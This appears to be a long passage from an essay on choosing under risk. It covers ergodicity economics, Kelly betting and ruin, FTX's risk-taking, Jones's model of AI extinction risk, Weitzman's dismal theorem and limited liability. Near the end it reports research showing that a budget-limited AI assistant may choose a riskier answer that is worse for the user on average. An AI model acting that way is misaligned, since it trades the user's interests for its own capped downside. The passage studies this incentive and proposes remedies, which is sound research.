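Most economists disagree with Peters's claim about how people should choose. In *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020), Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. Two rounds of the coin are the same as a single gamble with a 25 percent chance of gaining 125 percent, a 50 percent chance of losing 10 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing 64 percent. The theory can be used to value that gamble like any other, with no averaging over time or across many people.

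They also ask whether anyone would choose a process that shrinks $10,000 to half a cent in three rounds over a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of $10 million and a 0.1 percent chance of nothing. The process has the higher average growth rate, because the gamble's chance of ending with exactly zero makes its average minus infinity. This is a fair objection to growth as a universal rule, though the same example also counts against logarithmic utility.

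Alexis Akira Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' Is Pseudoscience* (2023) is harsher. Toda says ergodicity economics has produced no falsifiable implications and, after more than ten years, still gives no advice in some simple and common situations.

The school's main reply is that expected utility theory is the one with too much freedom. It lets the analyst pick a utility function to fit whatever people do, whereas ergodicity economics derives the function from the dynamics. In 2023 Oliver Hulme, Peters and several colleagues also published a reply to two other critics, Matthew Ford and John Kay. An appendix calculates that the most likely wealth in the coin game falls by about 5 percent a round, but this supports only the mathematics, which was not in question.

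The argument still lacks a reason for an individual to want the highest growth rate over time. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, a paper sympathetic to Peters, openly adopts a "decision axiom" from a recent work by Peters and Alexander Adamou that players seek to maximise the time-average growth rate of their capital. He sets personal risk tolerance aside. But this axiom is the third premise of the original argument, so Harriet can still reject it.

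### The Copenhagen experiment

The evidence supports the theory as a description of behaviour more than Toda allows. The theory predicts that the same person will be more averse to risk when gains and losses multiply her wealth than when they add to it or subtract from it. David Meder and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this in Copenhagen with about twenty people, who gambled for fixed sums on one day and on another day took gambles that multiplied their wealth in the game.

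The subjects' choices fitted a roughly linear utility function when outcomes were added to their wealth and a roughly logarithmic one when outcomes multiplied it. In each version of the experiment, choosing by that function would have made wealth grow fastest. A person with one fixed utility function over money should not change in this way, so the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of expected utility theory.

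Arne Vanhoyweghen and colleagues ran a related test, though not a replication, in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022). They put some subjects under time pressure. Time pressure made no difference to choices between additive gambles, but when the gambles were multiplicative, the hurried subjects were more likely to pick the option with the higher growth rate.

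These are small laboratory games, and people do not always maximise growth. Some of Haghani and Dewey's players staked everything on one toss, which no growth-maximiser would do. Even if everyone did maximise growth, it would not follow that they should. Evidence that some people have logarithmic utility would not contradict Samuelson, who wrote in *The Backward Art of Investing Money* that those people, and only those, should maximise the geometric mean.

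### Teaching growth to machines

The dispute has recently spread to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, usually with the goal of maximizing the expected total. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal if the designer cares how one deployed agent does over its lifetime.

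Their main example is the 1.5/0.6 coin. The agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction to stake on each toss. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, but the growth rate is highest, at about 0.6 percent a round, when the agent stakes a quarter. Wealth typically shrinks if it stakes more than half. In an experiment Baumann and colleagues describe, a standard algorithm called PPO learned a less extreme policy than staking everything, but its agents still ended with less than they started with.

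One of the three remedies reviewed is to estimate, from the data, a transformation of the agent's running total that turns multiplication into addition, as the logarithm does. PPO then trains on changes in the transformed total. With this change, PPO learned a winning policy for the coin and did better at two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm to a target. The method needs a record of earlier returns before it can start.

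Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, developed the second. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected total reward + λ × estimated growth rate,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 1 it learned to win the coin game. They also trained agents to balance the pole and to land a simulated spacecraft. In the landing task every non-zero λ they tried beat the ordinary method, and in the pole task most did. Both the median and the mean reward rose.

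It is less clear that growth was the reason. Rewards in these two tasks add rather than multiply, and Sheng and Baumann call the pole task relatively ergodic. To estimate the growth rate in the landing task, they add two successive rewards and take the square root of the sum's size, keeping its sign. Shrinking extreme rewards this way may steady the learning whether or not growth is the right goal. The theory behind the method also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which rules out permanent failure.

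In the third approach, the agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode, with its rewards unchanged. It learns to turn down risky options at about the point where they stop increasing growth, rather than where they stop increasing expected value. Baumann and colleagues explain that extremely lucky runs become so rare in a long episode that the average an agent experiences is close to the typical result. The agent becomes cautious because it almost never sees the runs that make the expected value so high. This is useful, but it hardly shows that those runs should not count.

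Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that resembles the firm in the release example. Each trip by a direct route through a crowd earns the robot about 89 points on average, with a 1 percent chance that someone destroys it. A safe route earns 80. They use the example to show that per-trip averages can mislead. But ordinary expected value, summed over all the robot's trips, already favors the safe route if it has at least 23 to make. The per-trip average misleads because it leaves out the robot's continuation value, and including that value does not require a growth rate.

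Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods have so far worked only in simple environments. They also leave open how to combine growth rates with the discounting of future rewards that most reinforcement learning uses.

### Choosing only once

Whether someone with $100 should stake it all on a single toss of the 1.5/0.6 coin is "indeterminate," according to Abramowitz, until the bettor says what will happen to her wealth afterward, including what other choices she expects to face. If she will keep staking everything on similar gambles, the typical result of the series is a reason to decline, but the long run is irrelevant if she plans to spend the money tomorrow. She should play if she maximizes expected value, since she gains $5 on average, but refuse if she uses logarithmic utility, since the toss is then worth only about $95 to her. Which criterion she should follow depends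 only on her own attitude to risk.

The growth theorem does not need identical bets, so a single choice can still be part of a long run. A firm that launches one risky product may go on to make hundreds of unrelated decisions with the same money. If the product can cost the firm only a small part of its reserve, it is sensible to consider growth over all those decisions. This argument weakens as the possible loss approaches the whole reserve, because a failure would then take away most of the later decisions too.

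Suppose the firm makes the scalable release only once. It would expose its entire $100 million to maximize expected profit, $94 million under logarithmic utility and $74 million under Harriet's utility function. With no later releases in which one policy could outgrow the others, the firm has to justify its choice by how much it would mind being left with nothing, $6 million or $26 million.

The typical result is an especially poor guide to the original release. Over 100 tosses of the coin, it shows a danger that the average obscures, but when the release is taken once, the typical result is a profit and the danger shows only in the average. An actor that simply wanted to be almost certain of ending ahead would go through with the release.

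## Logarithmic wealth and total loss

The growth-rate criterion forbids the original release, in which a catastrophe takes the firm's whole reserve. Expected value also counts against the release once the firm includes everyone's losses, but for largely different reasons. Because the growth-rate criterion uses the logarithm of wealth, it would forbid the release even if the risk were one in a trillion and nobody outside the firm could be harmed.

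### A score of minus infinity

The argument against the release is short.

1. The actor ranks options by the expected logarithm of its final wealth.
2. Ruin leaves the actor with nothing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.
3. Minus infinity times any probability above zero is still minus infinity, and no finite gain can offset it.

Every option with some chance of ruin therefore scores minus infinity, and any option with no chance of ruin ranks higher. Adding a fourth premise creates a problem.

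4. Every option carries some chance of ruin.

A firm that abandons its product still faces some everyday risk of total loss. Abandoning the product, releasing it at a 1 percent risk and releasing it at a 90 percent risk therefore all score minus infinity, so the firm cannot use the criterion to choose among them.

The fourth premise is hard to deny. A defender of the criterion could break the tie by choosing the option with the smallest chance of scoring minus infinity, but that is the strict lexicographic rule, which required 32 months of safety work to earn $20 million. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theory avoids the problem by excluding infinitely bad outcomes. It requires every outcome between the best and the worst to be exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and no such gamble exists if the worst outcome is worth minus infinity.

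The second premise is more fragile than it looks. Suppose a catastrophe leaves the firm with $2 of its $100 million. The expected change in the logarithm of its wealth from releasing today is

0.99 × ln(1.2) + 0.01 × ln(2 / 100,000,000) = 0.1805 − 0.1773,

or about +0.003. If the catastrophe leaves $1, the second term becomes −0.1842 and the score is about −0.004. Abandoning the product scores zero. So the firm should release today if a director has put two dollar bills where no creditor can find them, and should refuse if there is only one.

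Logarithmic utility treats every halving of wealth as equally bad, so going from $2 to $1 lowers utility as much as going from $100 million to $50 million. The penalty is infinite only at exactly zero wealth, although people often recommend logarithmic utility because it keeps a bettor away from ruin. The penalty for losing almost everything is fairly mild. For a firm with $100 million, losing all but one dollar changes utility by −18.4, and if the probability of that loss is 1 percent, a 99 percent chance of a 20 percent gain almost makes up for it. A firm that expected to keep one dollar after a failure would do best to spend two months on safety work and then release, while a firm that expected to keep nothing could never release, however long it worked.

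### Putting a limit on the penalty

One repair is to set a floor, treating any final wealth below some amount as if it were that amount. The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe the firm would then accept to release today.

| Floor | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 cent | 0.79 percent |
| $1 | 0.98 percent |
| $1 million | 3.8 percent |
| $10 million | 7.3 percent |

The ruined firm has nothing in any of these rows, so its accounts can't show which floor is right. The floor represents how bad ruin is, much like the fixed penalty in Arzac's formula, and stating the penalty directly would be clearer.

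Another repair is to use a utility function with a finite value at zero wealth. Cramer's square root is one such function, and a firm that used it would release at any risk up to 8.7 percent. Harriet's function, −1/wealth, does not work because it also falls to minus infinity. A function that is finite at zero can also be strict. For example, 1 − e^(−w/20), where w is wealth in millions, is zero at ruin and never exceeds 1, so a firm that is already wealthy gains very little from success. The firm here already has a utility of 0.993 and success would raise it only to 0.998, so it would release only if the risk were below about 0.43 percent.

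The firm could also treat ruin separately, by capping its probability and using the logarithm only to compare outcomes in which the firm survives. This keeps the Kelly rule for partial losses, where it works well. The cap is open to the same objections as other ruin limits, including that the cut-off is arbitrary, but the firm at least knows it is choosing one.

A recent AI system shows how this choice comes up in practice. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents. In reinforcement learning of this kind, the model attempts a task several times, and training then strengthens whatever it did in the better attempts. For long-horizon trading tasks, Zarov and colleagues wanted the model to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. But if one attempt in a group ends with nothing, its score is minus infinity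 and so is the group's average, which leaves no usable comparison. They replaced the logarithmic score with

(1/β) × (X^β / average of X^β in the group − 1),

where X is the factor by which an attempt multiplied its starting wealth. With β close to zero this is the Kelly score, and with β at 1 it is ordinary expected wealth. It can never fall below −1/β.

Zarov and colleagues set β to 0.2582, which limits the penalty to about −3.9 before a final rescaling. They chose this value to make the worst score match that of a standard training method with groups of 16, not to reflect how bad ruin is. The new scores rank attempts in nearly the same order as the Kelly scores, with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the standard method. But in large groups the method amounts to maximising the average of wealth^0.26, and a firm using that criterion would make the release at any risk up to 4.6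 percent. Choosing the penalty this way may be harmless in a simulated market, where a ruined agent starts again, but it would be a poor approach for a real company, for which ruin is final.

### Whose wealth counts

None of these repairs accounts for harm to other people. Like a ruin limit, the logarithm of the firm's own wealth gives the same result no matter how much an accident harms outsiders.

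The scalable release shows this more clearly, because the Kelly rule gives an answer there without infinities. Suppose each dollar lost in a failure also does $49 of harm to outsiders, the same proportion as in the original release. Under the rule, the firm still exposes $94 million of its first $100 million. On average, the firm gains $17.7 million from the first release and outsiders lose $46.1 million. Each dollar exposed therefore does about 30 cents more harm than good on average, so the best amount to expose is zero.

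The harm from a failure also grows with the firm's wealth. After five successes, the firm's wealth has more than doubled and it exposes $222 million. A failure would then do almost $11 billion of harm to people outside the firm. To the firm, this is the same bet as before because it always risks the same share of its own money.

One response is to take the logarithm of society's wealth instead. For a society with $1 trillion, the release is then as bad as a certain loss of $30.3 million, close to the expected loss of $30.2 million. The stakes are so small relative to total wealth that the logarithm's curvature hardly matters, and the growth-rate criterion gives nearly the same result as expected value.

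But a total leaves out who bears the loss. Suppose that the $4,900 million falls on 10,000 people who own $500,000 each and are left with $10,000. If the firm adds up the logarithms of everyone's wealth, this loss counts for about four times as much as the same sum spread thinly over many people who also own $500,000 each. That seems a better description of the harm. However, if even one of the 10,000 is left with nothing, the sum is minus infinity and the original problem returns. Anyone who wants to count each person's losses this way has to put a finite value on the worst that can happen to a person.

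### The altruist's argument for ignoring risk

Considering whose wealth counts has also led some people to take more risk. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said that he was making money to give it away, and that this changed how much risk he should take. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* sets out Bankman-Fried's reasoning in four steps.

1. A selfish person should be careful with money, because going broke is terrible and being extremely rich is not much better than being rich.
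2. The world's great problems would cost far more to solve than any single donor owns.
3. Donations therefore have no diminishing returns, and giving $2 billion does twice as much good as giving $1 billion.
4. A donor should therefore be risk-neutral and accept any bet with a positive expected gain, even one that stakes everything.

Constantin accepts the first step, sets aside doubts about the second and grants that the fourth follows from the third. Her main objection is that the third does not follow from the second. A problem may be able to absorb trillions of dollars, but a sensible donor funds the best projects first and then moves on to worse ones. Mosquito nets may give nearly constant returns for a while, but much of what Bankman-Fried's foundation supported was small new organisations, and the first million dollars given to one of these will probably do more good than the tenth.

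The strength of this objection depends on the donor's share of a cause's funding. Suppose the good that a cause does grows with the logarithm of its total funding, and a donor can make a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 percent chance of winning. The Kelly stake is then 2 percent of the cause's total funding, not of the donor's budget. A donor who supplies less than 2 percent of the funding can stake her whole giving budget, because losing it would barely affect the cause. A donor who supplies half the funding should stake only a small part of her budget. The linear argument therefore works for small donors, but not for someone who supplied as much of his causes' funding as Bankman-Fried did.

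Bankman-Fried's own example of risk-taking was FTX, which he thought had about a 20 percent chance of success and might have brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if it succeeded. The example does not depend on the argument because, as Constantin points out, selfish and cautious people would also take that chance if they had little to lose. A more revealing example is a bet he discussed in 2020, which wins 10 percent of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. For a bettor with $100,000, Kelly's formula gives a stake of about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000. Because the payoff is so large, a bettor who repeatedly staked half her money would still see it grow, at a bit less than 40 percent of the Kelly rate. If she staked everything, a single loss would leave her with nothing to bet.

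FTX collapsed in November 2022 after secretly trading with customers' money and losing billions of dollars of it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Constantin thinks the company acted on the views about risk that Bankman-Fried had advocated, for example by borrowing against its own token, an arrangement that could fail as soon as the token's price fell.

The collapse is a limited test of the linear argument, though. Someone who follows the argument expects to go broke in most cases, so one bankruptcy doesn't refute it. The argument also concerned a donor's own fortune, while most of the losses fell on customers who had never agreed to the bet. Counting their losses in full would not have protected them. If a dollar does as much good for charity as for its owner, expected value favors gambling with a customer's deposit at a 51 percent chance of winning. A Kelly bettor who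 treated deposits as part of her own wealth would have staked less of them, but still some. The customers needed a rule against using their money without their consent, and none of the criteria for sizing bets includes one.

### A civilisation as the gambler

The economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a much larger bet, with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would play and keep playing. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nothing, he answered, as Constantin quotes him, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

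After ten rounds there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths and otherwise there are none, for an average of about 1.22. The average rises with every round, so a risk-neutral player always prefers to play one more. But if the player never stops, everything disappears with probability one and the average is zero. Following the risk-neutral rule at every step therefore leads to the worst available plan. The average is high after any fixed number of rounds because the lucky worlds have a small but positive probability and hold everything that is left. Constantin instead attributes the high average to worlds with zero probability, but a commenter on her post pointed out that an event with zero probability adds nothing to an average.

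In debates about AI, some writers have used Kelly's rule to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat new technologies as a series of favorable bets. Petrol, refrigerants, medicines and nuclear power can all cause harm, but a society that tries such things and sometimes fails does much better than one that never tries. Under Kelly's rule, a gambler with good odds should bet often but never stake everything. With an AI that could destroy civilisation, society would be staking everything, so it can be bold about almost all other technology and still refuse this one.

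Critics have answered that researchers could proceed in stages, as a Kelly bettor would, building a little and then building more if nothing bad happens. This works only if early failures are small. Building a dangerous system in a hundred steps does not limit the loss at any step to a hundredth of the world, and the first serious failure might be a total loss.

Another reply is that refusing AI is also a gamble, because people might be less able to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic without its help. This reply again concerns the fourth premise, and it implies that every option scores minus infinity. A society also can't escape the risk just by refusing to build AI if other countries keep building it.

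The most damaging criticism is that Kelly's rule ignores how likely a total loss is. It gives the same answer to people who put the chance of disaster at one in a million and people who put it at one in two, although they should not reach the same decision. People who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s also feared catastrophe, and the argument's supporters think they were wrong. The supporters therefore have to show that a catastrophe from AI is more likely or would be more complete. The case against AI then depends on that evidence, and Kelly's rule adds little to it.

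### Jones on growth and extinction

An economic model can weigh growth against the risk of extinction if it gives extinction a finite value, as Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) does. In his first model, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. The growth and risk from all those years arrive at once, and if people survive, they keep their new level of consumption forever.

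The society should keep the AI running as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption at level c. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000 and consumption per person to be about $40,000, so today v is about 6. As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them compared with further consumption, and at some point they should switch the AI off.

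The answer depends on how quickly v rises. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions with a parameter γ, which measures how sharply the benefit of extra consumption falls. Utility is logarithmic when γ is 1 and has Harriet's form when γ is 2. He gives death a utility of zero and adds a constant to the utility function so that being alive is better than being dead. He assumes growth of 10 percent a year and an illustrative risk of 1 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up". With these figures, the society should stop when v reaches 10.

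| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, the society should never start, whichever utility function it has.

Under logarithmic utility, the firm should therefore reject a release that carries any risk of total loss, but a whole society can accept a one in three chance of extinction. This is because the growth-rate criterion treats ruin as living on zero wealth, which is infinitely bad, whereas Jones treats extinction as the loss of a life with a finite value. In Jones's model, the logarithm therefore matters only for large gains, whose utility rises without limit. With γ above 1, utility has a ceiling, so further riches soon stop being worth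 much risk.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when the AI is first used, followed by permanently faster growth. He compares a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent a year with a "singularity" that gives everyone infinite consumption at once. The AI may also halve yearly mortality from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking.

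| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the mortality | Singularity | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 percent | 57.2 percent | 93.4 percent | 95.1 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29.0 percent | 7.1 percent | 30.4 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 26.9 percent |

If utility is logarithmic in consumption, or less curved than that, a singularity that brings infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. If the curvature parameter γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a few percent risk of extinction.

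Longer lives matter far more than riches in the last two rows because the ceiling on utility doesn't limit their value. In Jones's words, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". In his calculation, future welfare shrinks by 2 percent a year, and halving mortality lowers that rate to 1.5 percent. This makes the future worth a third more, which would justify a 25 percent existential risk even if nobody's consumption rose.

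Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk for a singularity from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because there is more future to lose. If the AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because more future people benefit from the longer lives.

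The model adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each moment, so a life twice as long counts the same as two lives. It also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Jones says that many people think extinction is worse, and that the acceptable risks might be lower on that view. Someone who cares about humanity's survival as well as the number of years people live should not accept a 91 percent risk for longer lives.

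The model also treats people as if they were all alike. Jones points out that poor people gain the most from extra consumption and would accept more risk than rich people. Going ahead would therefore impose a risk that some people would refuse, and stopping would deny others a chance they would take.

Jones's 2023 model includes no way to make the AI safer, and he examined safety spending in a separate 2025 paper. The 2023 formulas can still give a rough value for delay. With γ at 2 and AI growth of 10 percent, waiting a year reduces total welfare by about 0.2 percent, so it is worthwhile if it lowers a 1 percent risk to about 0.82 percent or less. If the AI would also halve mortality, people it could have saved die during the delay, and waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls to about 0.36 percent or less.

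### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Jones could choose a finite value for the worst case because the society in his model either survives in comfort or dies. The penalty can become infinite again if there are many possible outcomes in between, each poorer and less likely than the last. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows how this can happen even if no one's consumption ever reaches zero.

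Suppose that climate change reduces consumption to a fraction e^(−x) of today's level, where x is uncertain. With Jones's utility functions, an extra unit of consumption is then worth e^(γx) times what it is worth today. If x has a heavy tail, the average of e^(γx) is infinite for every positive γ, which is also why the insurer with heavy-tailed claims had no value for R. A guaranteed extra unit of future consumption would therefore be worth an unlimited sacrifice now. According to Nordhaus's (2010) summary of the theorem, society has "an indefinitely large expected loss" from unlikely disasters, and cost-benefit analysis stops working.

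Weitzman argues that heavy tails are hard to avoid for a danger nobody has experienced, because past observations reveal little about how likely an extreme event is and the estimate therefore depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. His example is the warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. He averaged 22 published studies and got about a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for gases that warming would release from frozen soils, he settled on 5 percent for more than 10°C and 1 percent for more than 20°C, within about two centuries. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers, since any sufficiently heavy tail gives the same result.

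In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. It requires both a heavy tail and a utility function that becomes infinitely steep as consumption approaches zero. If people could always keep at least 1 percent of today's consumption, then with γ at 2 an extra unit would be worth at most 10,000 times what it is worth today, so its average value would be finite.

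Weitzman made the total finite by adding a parameter for how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilisation, similar to the value of a statistical life, and he did not claim that society should give up everything to prevent warming. He thought this parameter was presumably very large and could affect climate policy more than the discount rate that economists usually argue about. He answered Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its technical details (Weitzman 2011).

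The simple ideas still hold despite Nordhaus's objection. An analyst can compare policies again once the worst case has a finite value. But if that value is very large, an analyst who ignores outcomes with less than a 1 percent chance may leave out most of the expected loss. In the example, the firm knows that a catastrophe does $5,000 million of harm. If it knew only that the harm would probably be about that much and could be far greater, it would have to decide how bad the worst case could be before it could judge whether four months of safety work was enough.

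## Losses larger than the actor can pay

A firm that causes an accident can lose only what it owns, however much harm it does to others. This limit is called *limited liability*. (Company law uses the term more narrowly, to mean that shareholders lose at most what they invested.) A firm that considers only its own money therefore needn't share Weitzman's worry about how bad the worst case could be, because the most it can lose is fixed, here at $100 million.

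Releasing today is worth minus $30.2 million to everyone together, but to the firm, in millions of dollars, it is worth

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = +18.8.

The gap of $49 million is 1 percent of the $4,900 million that falls on outsiders. If the accident did H million dollars of harm in all, the release would be worth 19.8 − 0.01 × H million dollars to everyone combined. This value is zero at the break-even harm of $1,980 million, and above that the release does more harm than good on average. The firm's own calculation gives the same result for any harm of $100 million or more.

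The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is one in six if the firm counts only its own losses, but one in 251 if it counts everyone's.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such a party may take up an activity it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm, and then spend too little on care. Someone with $30,000, for instance, treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Shavell also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, and then invests too little in its safety.

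The release firm has the same two incentives. When all the harm is counted, the best plan is to do four months of safety work and then release, which is worth about $4.9 million. The best plan for the firm itself is to do no safety work, because the work costs the firm more than it saves it.

The liability rule makes some difference. Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays whenever it causes harm. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that a party may take proper care under negligence even when its assets fall short of the harm, because meeting the standard removes the liability altogether. If a court required four months of safety work, a firm would need a reserve of about $2,400 million before it chose to comply. Under strict liability, it would need about $4,800 million before it chose to do the same work. The $100 million firm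 does no safety work under either rule. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability does better when care costs money rather than effort. In this example safety work costs money and negligence still does better, so the ranking seems to depend on the details.

Such firms also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of his premium would cover harm he would never have had to pay for himself. The release firm would have to spend about $49 million on insurance against an accident that costs it $1 million on average.

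### Why a small reserve can make an actor bolder

Take an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20. To an actor with a reserve of 100, this is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

An actor with 5 can lose only 5, so to that actor the same gamble is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = +2.5.

The gamble still loses 5 on average in total. The actor gains 2.5 on average, but whoever bears the rest of the loss is worse off by 7.5. Any actor with a reserve below 10 gains on average by taking the gamble.

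Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, by contrast, people should become more careful as they get poorer. Whether a struggling firm becomes more or less careful depends on whether its managers fear its failure or have already accepted it.

Economists call the second attitude *gambling for resurrection*. Suppose a bank has assets of 95 and owes its depositors 100. If it closes today, its owners get nothing. If it takes the gamble above and wins, it has 105 and the owners keep 5, so the gamble is worth 2.5 to them. The depositors' expected payment falls from 95 to 87.5. A healthy bank usually avoids such bets because it could lose its continuation value, but this bank has almost none to lose.

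Many American savings and loan associations were in this position in the 1980s. The government insured their deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money, and some managers invested it in speculative property and risky bonds. Taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that research on banks often starts from this incentive to take risks. If the price of deposit insurance does not rise with the risk of a bank's loans, regulators may need to limit the risk some other way.

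Ordinary firms gamble for resurrection too. In the early 1970s Frederick Smith, the founder of Federal Express, took the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won about $27,000 at blackjack, which helped pay a fuel bill. One of his executives later recalled Smith explaining that the planes could not have flown anyway without money for fuel.

### AI agents that run on a budget

An AI agent can acquire the same incentives without anyone giving it a taste for risk. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, extend the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues, in which the task ends when the budget runs out, to show how. The agent simply maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. If R is the reward from its next action, its value at budget b is

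E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) × (value of the remaining rounds at b′),

where the sum runs over the budgets b′ above zero that the agent might have next. The first term contains the agent's limited liability. It cuts every loss off at b, which favors risk. The second is a survival term, the agent's continuation value, which favors caution.

In one example, an assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out. The budget gains 10 points when the user is satisfied and 1 when the user is neutral. It loses 20 when the user is dissatisfied and 100 when the user is very dissatisfied.

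| Action | Possible results | Average reward | Average the agent counts at a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90 percent satisfied, 10 percent dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95 percent satisfied, 5 percent very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the agent picks the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. It would do the same at any budget below 50. When many rounds remain, the survival term dominates, and an agent with a low budget asks harmless questions to build up trust slowly.

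Jarne Ornia and colleagues derive two remedies mathematically but do not test them on a trained system. They show that a harsher penalty for the bad outcome does not help, because a score of −1,000 for a very dissatisfied user still counts as −10 to an agent with a budget of 10. One remedy is to reward the safe alternative instead, in this case by adding more than 8 points to the score for a neutral result. This is certain to work only if some available action has no possible result in common with the dangerous one. The moderate answer does not meet this condition, because both it and the dangerous answer can leave the user satisfied.

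The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the remaining task divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and risky actions. In the assistant example, the agent stopped choosing the risky answer at low budgets once its planning horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But a longer horizon only gives the agent more of its own future to protect, and it still gives no weight to harm beyond its budget.

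They also gave five language models from early 2025 or before a small version of the problem. The player has $1 and chooses between a sure gain of $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. With three rounds to play, the gamble is the better first move, with an expected final wealth of about $6.88 against $6.50. Three reasoning models chose it, but switched to the safe option when the game had ten rounds or when the prompt told them to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning always played safe. These are only a handful of answers to a few prompts, and the reasoning was uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer in the ten-round game, but it overlooked the cap on losses that the test was about and valued a final gamble at zero, as if a player with $1 would have to pay the full $10.

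### Compulsory insurance and minimum reserves

Harsher penalties don't work against the firm because it has only $100 million to lose. It would lose the same amount whether a court ordered it to pay $5 billion or $50 billion. An effective remedy has to bring in somebody else's money or take effect before the accident.

Compulsory insurance makes the insurer's money available to pay for losses that the firm cannot. If the law made the firm insure the full $5,000 million, a fair premium for releasing today would be about $49 million, so the firm would not release today. After four months of safety work, the premium would be about $3 million and the firm would make about $4.9 million on average, so it would choose this plan, which is also the best one for everyone.

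This works only if the insurer can see the safety work and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise the firm would pay the same premium whether or not it did the work, so it would do none. The insurer would expect this and charge $49 million, and a worthwhile release would never happen. Shavell's later paper adds that the premium itself weakens the incentive to be careful, because a person with $200,000 who pays $30,000 for cover has only $170,000 left to lose.

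The law could instead require a minimum reserve. In Shavell's model, the best insurance requirement beats the best minimum reserve if insurers can observe care, but may do worse if they can't. A minimum reserve also excludes people who could pay for the average harm they cause but not for the worst case. Shavell's example is a chemical plant whose accidents might cost millions but cost about $100,000 on average. A $2 million minimum would exclude some owners willing to pay the $100,000. For this reason, the best minimum in his model is always lower than the full harm. In the release example, a minimum of $2,000 million would stop an immediate release, but a firm with exactly that much would do two months of safety work instead of four.

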